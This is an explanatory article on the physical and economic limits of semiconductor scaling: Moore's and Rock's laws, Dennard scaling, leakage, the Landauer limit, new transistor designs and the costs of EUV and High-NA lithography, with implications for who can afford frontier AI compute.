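# The limits of exponential hardware growth, and who could build advanced computers if cheap scaling ended

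## Moore's law, Rock's law and what "cheap scaling" means

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries a circuit of transistors, the electrical switches that store and process data. For about sixty years, chipmakers have put more transistors on each chip and made each transistor cheaper. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. For much of that time, transistors also used less energy as they shrank. "Cheap scaling" means that each generation of chips has more transistors, and that each transistor costs less and uses less energy. Engineers have worried for decades about how long cheap scaling can last. A newer worry is who could still build the most advanced computers if it ended.

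### From design to finished chip

Silicon is a semiconductor, which means it conducts electricity better than an insulator but worse than a metal. Adding traces of other elements, or "doping" it, changes how well it conducts, which lets manufacturers build switches in it.

Making a chip starts with design, according to *The Lifecycle of a Semiconductor Chip*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Engineers first decide the chip's function, size, power use and cost. They then translate the functions into circuit logic, give every component a position on the silicon, and check that a factory can make the result.

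That factory, called a fab, works on wafers, which are silicon discs usually 300 mm across with room for many chips. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, remove part of the film, and etch or dope the silicon underneath, then repeat the process for each further layer. A wafer goes through thousands of steps over several weeks, according to Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* (2025). A saw or laser then cuts it into chips for testing and packaging. An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Its package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of fast memory beside the processor. HBM is the most expensive component, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

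Intel is one of the few companies that both design and make chips. Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm only design chips, and pay foundries, companies that make other firms' designs, to manufacture them. The largest foundry by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The database behind the OECD's *The chip landscape* lists 1,326 chip factories, or fabs, in production, but most make older kinds of chip. *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (Singh, Sargent and Sutter, 2023), a report for the US Congress, cites an estimate that 84% of world capacity in 2021 was for generations above "16 nm".

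Those generations are called nodes and have names such as "5 nm" or "2 nm" (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Until around 2000, the name gave the length of the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current, as IEEE Spectrum explained. Engineers then found other ways to pack transistors closer, and the industry kept lowering the number in the name even though it no longer matched the gate length. Intel's 22 nm node had 26 nm gates, according to *The Node Is Nonsense*, and McKenzie (2023), a Physics World columnist, wrote that the gates on a "2 nm" chip are closer to 50 nm apart.

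In mid-2026, the leading edge, or most advanced node in mass production, was TSMC's 2 nm. Sohail (2026) reported in *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* that one plant alone had reached 20,000 2 nm wafers a month by July. TSMC planned to start mass production of A16, a "1.6 nm" node, in the last quarter of the year. If the node names were lengths, going from 2 nm to 1.6 nm would raise density by 56%. The Korean journalist 황 (2026) put the actual gain at 8–10% in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*.

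### Moore's claim about cost

In 1965 integrated circuits were a few years old, and many customers still preferred to wire separate components together. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, wanted to show that integrated circuits had a future, largely because they would be cheaper. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from the fact that a simple chip costs about as much to make and package as one with a few more components. Adding components therefore lowers the cost per component. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin it.

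Suppose every chip costs $10 to make. With 10 components per chip and 90% of chips working, each working component costs $1.11. With 50 components and 60% working, it costs 33 cents. With 200 components and only 10% working, the cost rises to 50 cents. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest for chips of moderate complexity.

In 1965, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. His yearly doubling referred to "the complexity for minimum component costs", which is the number of components on the most economical chip rather than on the largest one a laboratory could make. A manufacturer that doubles the transistors on a chip at three times the cost therefore doesn't meet Moore's original definition, though it does meet the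 popular version of the law. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, stressed that Moore had based a technical forecast on economic reasoning and five data points.

Ten years later, Moore broke the growth down by source. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning better devices and layouts that wasted less of the surface. Designers had by then used up most of the wasted surface, and Moore expected them to gain only one more factor of four. With this major source of progress running out and the others continuing, he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's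 Law*, later showed that it had slowed immediately. The familiar two-year version of the law therefore began as a forecast of a slowdown.

### What one transistor costs

A simple identity connects the price of manufacturing with the price of its product:

cost per transistor = cost of a processed wafer ÷ number of working transistors on it

The number of working transistors on a wafer is the density (transistors per square millimetre) times the wafer's usable area times the yield, the share of chips that work. A more expensive wafer can therefore still produce cheaper transistors if density rises faster than the wafer's cost. If a new node doubles density at the same yield and its wafers cost 40% more, each transistor costs 30% less. If density rises by only 20% instead, each transistor costs about 17% more.

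TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, and reported figures vary widely. Design & Reuse, a trade publication, put a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at $30,000 or more, while PhoneArena cited a later report of $22,000 to $24,000 for 2 nm. If a 2 nm wafer costs $30,000, it must hold 50% more working transistors than a 3 nm wafer to keep the cost per transistor the same, but at $22,000 to $24,000 it needs only 10–20% more.

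The identity covers only the processed silicon. It leaves out an AI chip's memory and packaging, as well as its design, which has become a large fixed cost. Singh and colleagues cite about $51 million to design and prototype a 28 nm chip in 2011 and about $542 million for a 5 nm chip in 2020. The 5 nm figure adds little to the cost of each chip for a company that sells millions, but it adds about $54,000 per chip for a company that needs ten thousand.

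### Five quantities behind one name

Mollick concluded that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another, and that the revisions kept it looking accurate. By 1995 Moore was joking that the term covered nearly anything in the industry that plotted as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. People use the name for at least five different quantities.

| Quantity | Unit | What can improve it besides smaller transistors |
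|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | transistors per square millimetre | tighter layouts, stacking |
| Cost per transistor | dollars per working transistor | higher yield, cheaper wafers |
| Energy per operation | joules per arithmetic operation | specialised circuits, less precise arithmetic |
| Compute per dollar (price-performance) | operations per dollar of hardware | better chip designs, less precise arithmetic, lower profit margins |
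| Total compute | operations per second, all chips together | more fabs, more spending |

They have not slowed together. Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, broke down in the mid-2000s, while density kept rising. The decline in cost per transistor stalled later. A chart in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors*, with data from the chip designer Qualcomm, shows the cost falling in line with Moore's law from 2004 to about 2012 and then levelling off. A 2026 estimate shows it rising. In the cost model behind Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at TSMC's 5 nm node and about $11 at A16. The firm had to piece together the model's inputs and is more confident in the direction of the change than in the exact figures.

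Compute per dollar has nevertheless kept improving. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet by Epoch AI's figures the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Designers achieved this partly by arranging transistors better for AI work and partly by using shorter numbers, since halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, so there is little left to gain from shortening numbers further. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years over the longer run. For 2023 to 2025, it weighted each chip by its share of spending and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

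Energy efficiency is also still rising. Epoch AI gives both a 40% yearly gain and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which are inconsistent because a 40% yearly gain doubles efficiency in about two years. Its example of Nvidia's B200 chip, which does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, fits the 2.7-year doubling time better.

Total compute also depends on how much buyers spend. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as a year before, spending must be growing roughly 1.7-fold a year. If price-performance stopped improving, the world's stock of compute would still grow fast as long as buyers kept raising their budgets.

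### From physics to ownership

Rock's law, or Moore's second law, is the observation that the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025). Moore recalled that a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The two laws can hold at once. If a new fab costs twice as much as one built four years earlier but makes four times as many transistors, the capital cost per transistor halves. But the owner has to raise the full amount before selling any chips, so transistors can get cheaper while the number of companies able to make them shrinks. Moore also noticed that capital costs were rising faster than the industry's revenue, and came to think that "financial realities" would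 set the pace of progress.

The physical limits of transistor scaling could affect who controls advanced computing. As the parts of a transistor approach the size of a few atoms, each further shrink becomes harder and requires more expensive machines and fabs, which fewer companies can afford. If computing then stops getting cheaper, anyone who wants more of it has to spend more, and the largest computers end up with large companies and states. Each step in this argument can fail. Better chip design can make up for slower shrinking, as it has in AI chips, and revenue from a growing market can cover the cost of more expensive fabs. The step from few makers to few owners is the weakest, because a single foundry can supply many buyers, as TSMC already does by making AI chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

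AI forecasters care about this because recent progress has depended so heavily on compute. Epoch AI, which describes the story as "dominated by scale", reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. This implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times more training compute each year. Cheaper computation accounts for less of the growth than rising budgets do, but it may last longer. A budget that grows 3.5-fold a year is ten times larger in under two years, and few companies or governments could keep that up for long. Once budgets level off, further growth in training compute has to come mainly from cheaper hardware or longer training runs.

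## Physical limits on smaller and more efficient transistors

Power use was the first thing to stop cheap scaling, for reasons that have little to do with how finely a factory can print. Neighbouring gates on a "2 nm" chip are still about 250 silicon atoms apart, but leakage, heat and slow wires already limit what designers can do with them.

### Dennard scaling and its end

A transistor has a source and a drain, joined by a short channel of silicon, and a gate that sits over the channel behind a thin insulating layer. Voltage on the gate lets current flow from source to drain. To switch the transistor, the circuit has to charge or discharge the gate and the wire leading to it, which takes power:

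P = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance (the charge that gate and wire hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second.

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM laid out rules for shrinking transistors, which Communications of the ACM summarised as smaller widths, thinner layers and heavier doping. Suppose engineers divide every length, and the voltage, by a factor k. Capacitance falls by k, because the gate's area shrinks by k² while the insulator gets k times thinner. The shorter channel switches k times as fast. Each transistor then uses

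(C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f) = CV²f / k²

and since k² as many transistors fit into the same area, the power per area stays constant. With k = 1.4, a new generation brought twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and the chip got no hotter.

If the voltage stays fixed, each transistor uses (C/k) × V² × (k × f) = CV²f, the same power as before. Power per area then rises by a factor of k², doubling every generation. If designers also keep the frequency fixed, it rises only by a factor of k.

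Processor makers largely chose to hold clock speeds down. Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling (Markov, 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). Forecasters had expected 10 GHz processors at the 45 nm node, but actual speeds were 3 to 4 GHz. Makers used the extra transistors to build several parallel processor cores, which help only when software can divide its work among them. The arithmetic in AI models is unusually easy to divide this way.

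### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off still leaks a little current. Electrons in the source face an energy barrier, which the gate voltage raises or lowers. Their thermal energies vary, so a few always get across, and their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. In a conventional transistor, cutting the current tenfold therefore takes a change in gate voltage of at least

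(k_B × T / q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at 300 K

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron. At 100 °C the minimum is 74 millivolts.

A transistor with a threshold of 300 millivolts is five 60-millivolt steps below the threshold when there is no voltage on its gate. Each step cuts the current at most tenfold, so the transistor still leaks at least a 100,000th of the current it carries at the threshold. If designers lower the threshold to 120 millivolts, only two steps remain, and leakage rises a thousandfold. They could keep the threshold and lower only the supply voltage, but that leaves less voltage to drive current through a transistor that is on, so the circuit slows down.

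The formula doesn't include any of the transistor's dimensions, so shrinking it doesn't help. Better engineering can't gain much either, because experimental IBM transistors already need only about 70 millivolts per tenfold change in current, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026).

Leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1 micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nm (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). Roadmaps from the early 2000s projected that leakage would exceed switching power by the end of the decade. It didn't, partly because transistors changed shape and partly because chipmakers began lowering the voltage more slowly.

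Supply voltages are now around 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum for a working logic circuit is 36 millivolts, but a transistor at that voltage carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues cite simulations in which circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, and a separate estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would roughly halve the switching energy. Markov put the possible saving at up to 100-fold for circuits that run near or below their threshold voltage, but these circuits are slow, so an owner would have to buy more chips to do the same work in the same time.

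### Thin layers, short channels and uneven transistors

Dennard's rules also require a thinner insulator under the gate. By the 22 nm node it was about 0.5 nm thick, or a few atoms. Electrons can pass through a barrier that thin even without the energy to climb over it, an effect called quantum tunnelling, and the leakage current rises steeply with each atomic layer removed. Chipmakers reduced this leakage by replacing silicon dioxide with "high-k" materials, which transmit the gate's electric field better, so the layer can be several times thicker without weakening the gate's control of the channel.

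Shortening the channel also costs the gate some of its control, because the drain's electric field lowers the barrier when source and drain are close together. These short-channel effects increase leakage and push the voltage needed for a tenfold change in current further above 60 millivolts. FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides, restored much of the control. Ho and colleagues calculated the effect on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. The idle chip would waste 520 watts at the leakage reported for older flat transistors, but about 0.01 watts at the leakage measured in one FinFET design. That design is a favourable example, but the gap is large enough to explain why the old forecasts failed.

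When a transistor's gate is only a few nanometres long, electrons start to tunnel straight from source to drain. Estimates of the shortest workable gate range from 0.5 to about 3 nm. McKenzie described a laboratory transistor made of one molecule ringed by 12 indium atoms, but nobody can make billions of those on a wafer. Manufacturers don't expect to get near such sizes soon. In the 2022 industry roadmap, the gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next) falls only from 48 nm at the 3 nm node to 38 nm by 2037.

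Transistors also vary more from one to the next as they shrink. Under Dennard's rules the number of doping atoms in a channel falls by k², so it halves every generation. Chance variation in a count of n atoms is about √n atoms, or 1% of 10,000 atoms but 10% of 100. Transistors with identical designs therefore turn on at different voltages, and designers have to set the supply voltage high enough for the worst of them. FinFETs reduce this variation but don't eliminate it.

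### Wires, memory cells and heat

Transistors get faster as they shrink, but wires get slower over a given distance. Halving a wire's width and thickness quadruples its resistance per millimetre and hardly changes its capacitance, so a signal takes about four times as long to travel a millimetre. Connections between neighbouring transistors also get shorter, which offsets the slowdown, but connections across the chip do not get shorter. For these long connections, designers use thicker wires and insert amplifiers called repeaters. In 2014, Markov reported that 50–80% of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters, and that a signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle.

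Wires also use much of the energy. Ho and colleagues give about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a 16-bit arithmetic operation and 600 for sending one bit across a chip. Reading one bit from separate memory chips takes about 5,000. So fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, and smaller transistors do little to change that.

Designers therefore keep as much data as they can on the processor, in static memory (SRAM). An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of transistors, usually six, that keep each other on or off. The transistors are already packed tightly, and the bit can flip if they differ too much from one another. TSMC's smallest cell has stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres since the 5 nm node in 2020, according to 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026). TSMC plans to get below 0.017 in 2028 with A14, its "1.4 nm"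 node. That would shrink the cell by about a fifth in eight years, whereas doubling density every two years would have shrunk it to a sixteenth of its size. On a chip that is half logic and half SRAM, doubling only the logic density shrinks the chip by 25%, rather than the 50% from doubling both.

All of this energy ends up as heat. The H100 uses up to 700 watts and its processor measures 814 square millimetres, or about 86 watts per square centimetre if nearly all the heat comes from the processor. Ho and colleagues treat about 10% of transistors switching in each clock cycle as typical. Given that figure, a forecast relayed by Markov that power limits would soon keep 99% of a chip switched off at any moment now looks too pessimistic.

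### The Landauer limit and a real switch

However well engineers solve these problems, thermodynamics sets a minimum for conventional computing. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory, and the surroundings have to take up at least as much entropy as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer calculated the smallest amount of heat as

E = k_B × T × ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

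An experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, switching a real logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit.

Part of this gap has to remain because heat can flip bits. In a simple model, the probability that heat flips a bit in any one clock cycle is e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the height of the energy barrier that holds the bit. At the Landauer energy, this probability is one half. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock of 1.83 GHz, so there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ opportunities for an error each second. Keeping the whole chip below one expected error a year takes a barrier of about 64 k_BT, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 90 times the Landauer limit.

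Charging the wires takes far more energy. Ho and colleagues infer that each switching transistor on the H100 charges about 240 nm of wire. At 0.7 volts and the usual capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre, charging that length takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or about 8,000 times the limit, not counting the transistor itself.

Circuits could in principle go below the Landauer limit if they never erased information and recovered the energy stored in each switch. Such reversible circuits exist in laboratories, including superconducting ones that work at 4 K, but Markov noted that they apparently do not scale to large sizes.

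### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI, estimated where conventional chips will end up between today's efficiency and the thermodynamic limit. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × V²)

They assume one wire per switch and 4-bit arithmetic, and leave out leakage because they found it negligible in most cases. For each quantity, they chose a range of values that the best possible chip might reach.

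| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with heavy overhead |
| Capacitance of wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | a tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the gate pitch, for pitches of 2.5 to 38 nm |
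| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | lowest plausible value, up to the industry forecast |

A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain is probably between 40-fold and 1,000-fold. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, a 40-fold gain about 14 years, and a 1,000-fold gain about 27 years.

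The estimate depends heavily on judgement. The factor of 16 suits multipliers, whose size grows with the square of the number's length, but the wires that carry a number grow only in proportion to its length. With a factor of 4 instead, the remaining gain would be over 800-fold. But the model mainly includes the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out most of the energy used to fetch data, so the efficiency of a whole computer could level off much earlier. The ranges also assume that someone will find a way to build the best case, with gates as little as 2.5 nm apart, so the result is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

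A limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, while the chip itself cost $30,000 in 2023. Even if such chips became free, computing on them would get only 11 times cheaper.

### Loose and tight limits

Markov was sceptical of physical limits as forecasts. A limit is loose if real machines are far from it, and tight if they are close enough to be restricted by it. Limits calculated from the speed of light and quantum mechanics are too loose to be useful to engineers, since they would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 or even 600 years. The Landauer limit is also loose. Other limits looked tight until someone changed the assumptions behind them. For example, chipmakers printed features finer than a textbook formula seemed to allow with their light sources.

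One of the few limits that Markov considered reasonably tight concerns communication. Signals travel at a finite speed, so within t steps a processor can use results only from processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip, the number of those processors grows with t². Each can do t steps of work, so the total work grows with t³. A calculation that requires T steps of work therefore takes at least on the order of the cube root of T steps to finish, however many processors there are. In three dimensions, the minimum is on the order of the fourth root. For a trillion steps of work, the minimum is about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, ignoring constant factors. But this improvement requires an unlimited number of layers, and a stack of two or three gains little.

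Markov also cited an industry consensus in 2014 that Moore's law would last another 10 to 20 years, until between 2024 and 2034. Chipmakers' current plans run to 2029 and still include denser transistors, though the increases in density have become small.

### What new transistor designs can change

TSMC's 2 nm node and Intel's comparable 18A, on the market since 2025, use gate-all-around transistors. The gate wraps around each of a stack of thin horizontal sheets that form the channel, which gives it better control of the current than it has over the fin in a FinFET. TSMC (2026) puts the speed gain of its automotive 2 nm process at 15–20% over its 3 nm FinFET counterpart at the same power, though other changes between the nodes contribute to that gain.

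Backside power delivery relieves the crowded wiring on the front of the chip by moving the power lines to the back. Until recently, power and signal lines shared the front. As both got thinner, more voltage was lost on the way to the transistors, as 황 explained. Intel moved the power lines to the back of the wafer with 18A. Compared with similar front-side wiring, Intel (2026) reported 11% less area for the same circuit, a tenfold reduction in sudden voltage drops, and up to 6% more speed or over 15% less power. Processor cores that combined backside power with gate-all-around transistors ran about 30% faster at around 0.5 volts. This makes low voltages more practical, although it doesn't change the 60-millivolt rule.

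TSMC's first process with backside power is A16. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reported that it had been delayed to 2027. In November TSMC was still aiming for the end of 2026, but expected the first chips only about a year later, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). The gains matter mainly for large chips that use a lot of power, and Nvidia is reportedly the first customer.

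TSMC plans to follow with A14 in 2028 and will present it at a conference on 12 December 2026, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). Intel aims to mass-produce its rival 14A process in 2029, according to Jeong's *Intel Accelerates 1.4nm Foundry Push, Targets Mass Production in 2029* (2026). The companies' own figures for the coming processes are below. N2 is TSMC's 2 nm node, and N2P is an improved version.

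| Process | Production | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 18A-P | trial production, 2026 | +9% | −18% | not given | 18A | Intel |
| TSMC A16 | late 2026 | +8–10% | −15–20% | +8–10% | N2P | VLSI Symposium |
| TSMC N2U | 2028 | +3–4% | −8–10% | +2–3% | N2P | TSMC |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | +10–15% | −25–30% | about +20% | N2 | IT之家 |
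| TSMC A13 | 2029 | not given | not given | 6% less area | A14 | TSMC |

A14 is the largest step in the table, but it would take almost four steps of 20% to double density. Under Dennard's rules, a 20% gain in density would by itself have made each transistor about 10% faster while also cutting its power by 17%. A14's customers have to choose between more speed and lower power, or take some of each.

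Stacking transistors could bring a larger gain in density. Nearly all processors combine two types of transistor, one that turns on at a high gate voltage and one that turns on at a low voltage, and place them side by side. A complementary FET, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other, so the pair takes up little more room than a single transistor does now. Samsung built such stacks with a gate pitch of 42 nm, and Intel built working inverters, the simplest logic circuit, at 45 nm, according to the VLSI Symposium. TSMC has connected 101 stages into a ring that switches continuously, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies*. The ring has roughly 200 transistors, while an AI chip has tens of billions. imec (2024), a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the chipmakers, has proposed a layout with two rows of CFETs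 for a future node called A7. Every TSMC process planned through 2029 uses unstacked transistors.

Stacking doesn't by itself reduce the energy a transistor uses to switch. If twice as many transistors share an area and each uses as much power as before, the heat per area doubles, as it did when the voltage stopped falling. Memory can be stacked because most of its transistors are idle at any moment. Many more are active in logic, and according to Communications of the ACM, removing their heat is very hard even on a flat chip.

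New materials could ease some of the remaining limits. Intel has tested ruthenium wires separated by air gaps, which cut capacitance by up to 35% and should cut the energy spent charging the wires by about as much. imec has made transistors whose channels are sheets of molybdenum disulphide or tungsten diselenide a few atoms thick. These should suffer less from short-channel effects, but their contacts are still at least 50 nm apart. Getting below 60 millivolts requires a different kind of switch, such as a tunnelling transistor, in which the gate controls how many electrons tunnel through a barrier instead of how many climb over it. Markov listed these among the candidates in 2014, but none of the processes TSMC has announced through 2029 uses them.

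## Lithography and the cost of each transistor

Lithography, the step that prints the circuit onto the wafer, largely determines whether denser transistors are also cheaper. A machine called a scanner shines light on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and projects a reduced image of the pattern onto a light-sensitive film, or resist, on the wafer. The scanner exposes one rectangular field at a time, moving the wafer between exposures until it has covered the whole surface. A leading-edge chip has dozens of patterned layers, and those with the finest features limit its density and cost the most to print.

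### How finely light can print

One formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in a single exposure:

R = k₁ × wavelength / NA

R is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The closer together the lines on a mask are, the more widely they scatter light, and the optics have to gather enough of it to rebuild the image. Finer patterns are therefore possible with shorter waves, which scatter less widely, or with optics that gather a wider cone. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the resist and the shape of the light source.

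| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | R at k₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Immersion scanners have water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light, which air and glass absorb, so they need mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* gives resolutions of 13 nm and 8 nm for these machines, which correspond to a k₁ of about 0.32. Engineers are still trying to lower k₁, according to IBM Research's *IBM demonstrates High NA EUV process capability*, but for regular lines it can't go below 0.25. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.25 would make the lines only 17% finer.

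### Several exposures for one layer

Factories print lines closer together than the formula allows by dividing a layer between several masks. They print every second line, etch it, coat the wafer again and print the lines in between. With immersion lithography, two exposures reduce R from 43 nm to about 21 nm, and four reduce it to about 11 nm. The second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of its intended place, or some wires end up too close together.

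A self-aligned variant avoids much of that risk. The factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. But this produces only regular stripes, so the factory has to use further masks to cut them into a circuit.

TSMC began double patterning at its 20 nm node. Doing the lithography twice doubled scanner use per wafer and lowered the yield, and the price per transistor rose slightly, according to Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*. Later nodes would have needed four immersion exposures for a layer that EUV prints in one. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the group behind the industry's roadmap, said EUV costs about half as much even though each machine is more expensive, according to New Electronics.

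EUV is now reaching the same limit. A single exposure can place lines as close as about 25 nm apart. The distance between the finest wires falls from roughly 40 nm at the 7 nm node to 21 nm at the 2 nm node, according to an imec roadmap in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026). To make wires 21 nm apart, a chipmaker has to expose the layer more than once or buy a High-NA machine.

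### Too few photons

A photon of EUV light, at 13.5 nm, carries 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nm, so the same amount of light energy contains one-fourteenth as many photons.

Suppose a scanner delivers 30 millijoules per square centimetre and the resist absorbs a fifth of the light. A square 12 nm across then absorbs about 590 photons, and that number varies randomly by about √590, or 24, which is 4%. A square 7 nm across absorbs about 200 photons, which vary by 7%. On a chip with billions of features, a few will get far too little light, and each can become a broken wire or a missing contact.

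More light reduces the problem, but halving the variation takes four times as much light. The scanner then has to spend longer on each field, so it prints fewer wafers an hour and each wafer costs more.

Sources disagree on whether High-NA makes this better or worse. Its images have sharper contrast, so the resist can tolerate more noise. In tests reported in imec's *High NA EUV lithography*, holes and pillars 29 nm apart needed about 60% less dose and were 18–42% more uniform in size. Chen objects in *High-NA Hard Sell* that High-NA images stay in focus over a depth of less than 30 nm. The resist has to be thinner than that, so it absorbs fewer photons. Older machines can also print the spacing used in imec's tests, but Chen's objection matters most for finer patterns.

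### One expensive exposure or several cheaper ones

An EUV machine cost $120–150 million when TSMC introduced its 5 nm node in 2020. The current version, now called Low-NA, costs about $235 million, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. Cutress puts the price of a High-NA machine at close to $380 million, and Tom's Hardware puts it at $400 million.

High-NA machines also print at most 429 square millimetres at a time, down from 858, because their wider optics shrink the mask's image more along one axis than along the other. A factory using High-NA would have to print a processor as large as the H100's in two halves and stitch them together.

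The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded from data IBM presented in 2025 that a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a Low-NA one (van Gerven, 2025, *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*). That ratio is higher than the ratio of the machine prices, partly because a High-NA scanner has to expose twice as many fields to cover a wafer.

A simple model shows when the expensive exposure pays. Let a Low-NA exposure cost 1, and let s be the cost of the coating, etching and cleaning that go with each exposure. Then

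n Low-NA exposures cost n × (1 + s)

one High-NA exposure costs 2.5 + s

If one High-NA exposure replaces three others, it is always cheaper. If it replaces two, it is cheaper only when s is above 0.5. SemiAnalysis found that a four-mask Low-NA sequence costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as one High-NA exposure. In this model, that range corresponds to s between 0.1 and 0.7, so High-NA could be either cheaper or more expensive than double patterning.

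The public argument has been about double patterning, which uses two Low-NA exposures in place of one High-NA exposure. SemiAnalysis' *ASML Dilemma* calculated that double patterning would cost significantly less, even for the 1.4 nm generation. Mark Phillips, Intel's director of lithography hardware, replied that High-NA is cheaper for the layers with the smallest features if a company plans its process around the machine (*High-NA EUV lithography is more cost-effective than low-NA EUV double patterning*).

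### Why Intel went first

On 15 July 2026 ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, announced that Intel was using High-NA machines in volume production. Intel uses them to print some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors. It makes these processors with its 18A process, which it designed for Low-NA machines, and it has approved both kinds of machine for those layers. Cutress reports that the two kinds give comparable yields. This is good evidence that High-NA works in a factory, but it doesn't show that High-NA saves money.

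Intel wants to gain experience with High-NA before its 14A process, for which the technology matters more. If something goes wrong on 18A, it can return to the older machines. It also wants to avoid repeating its last transition, when it hesitated over EUV and lost years. Laptop chips fit easily into High-NA's smaller exposure field.

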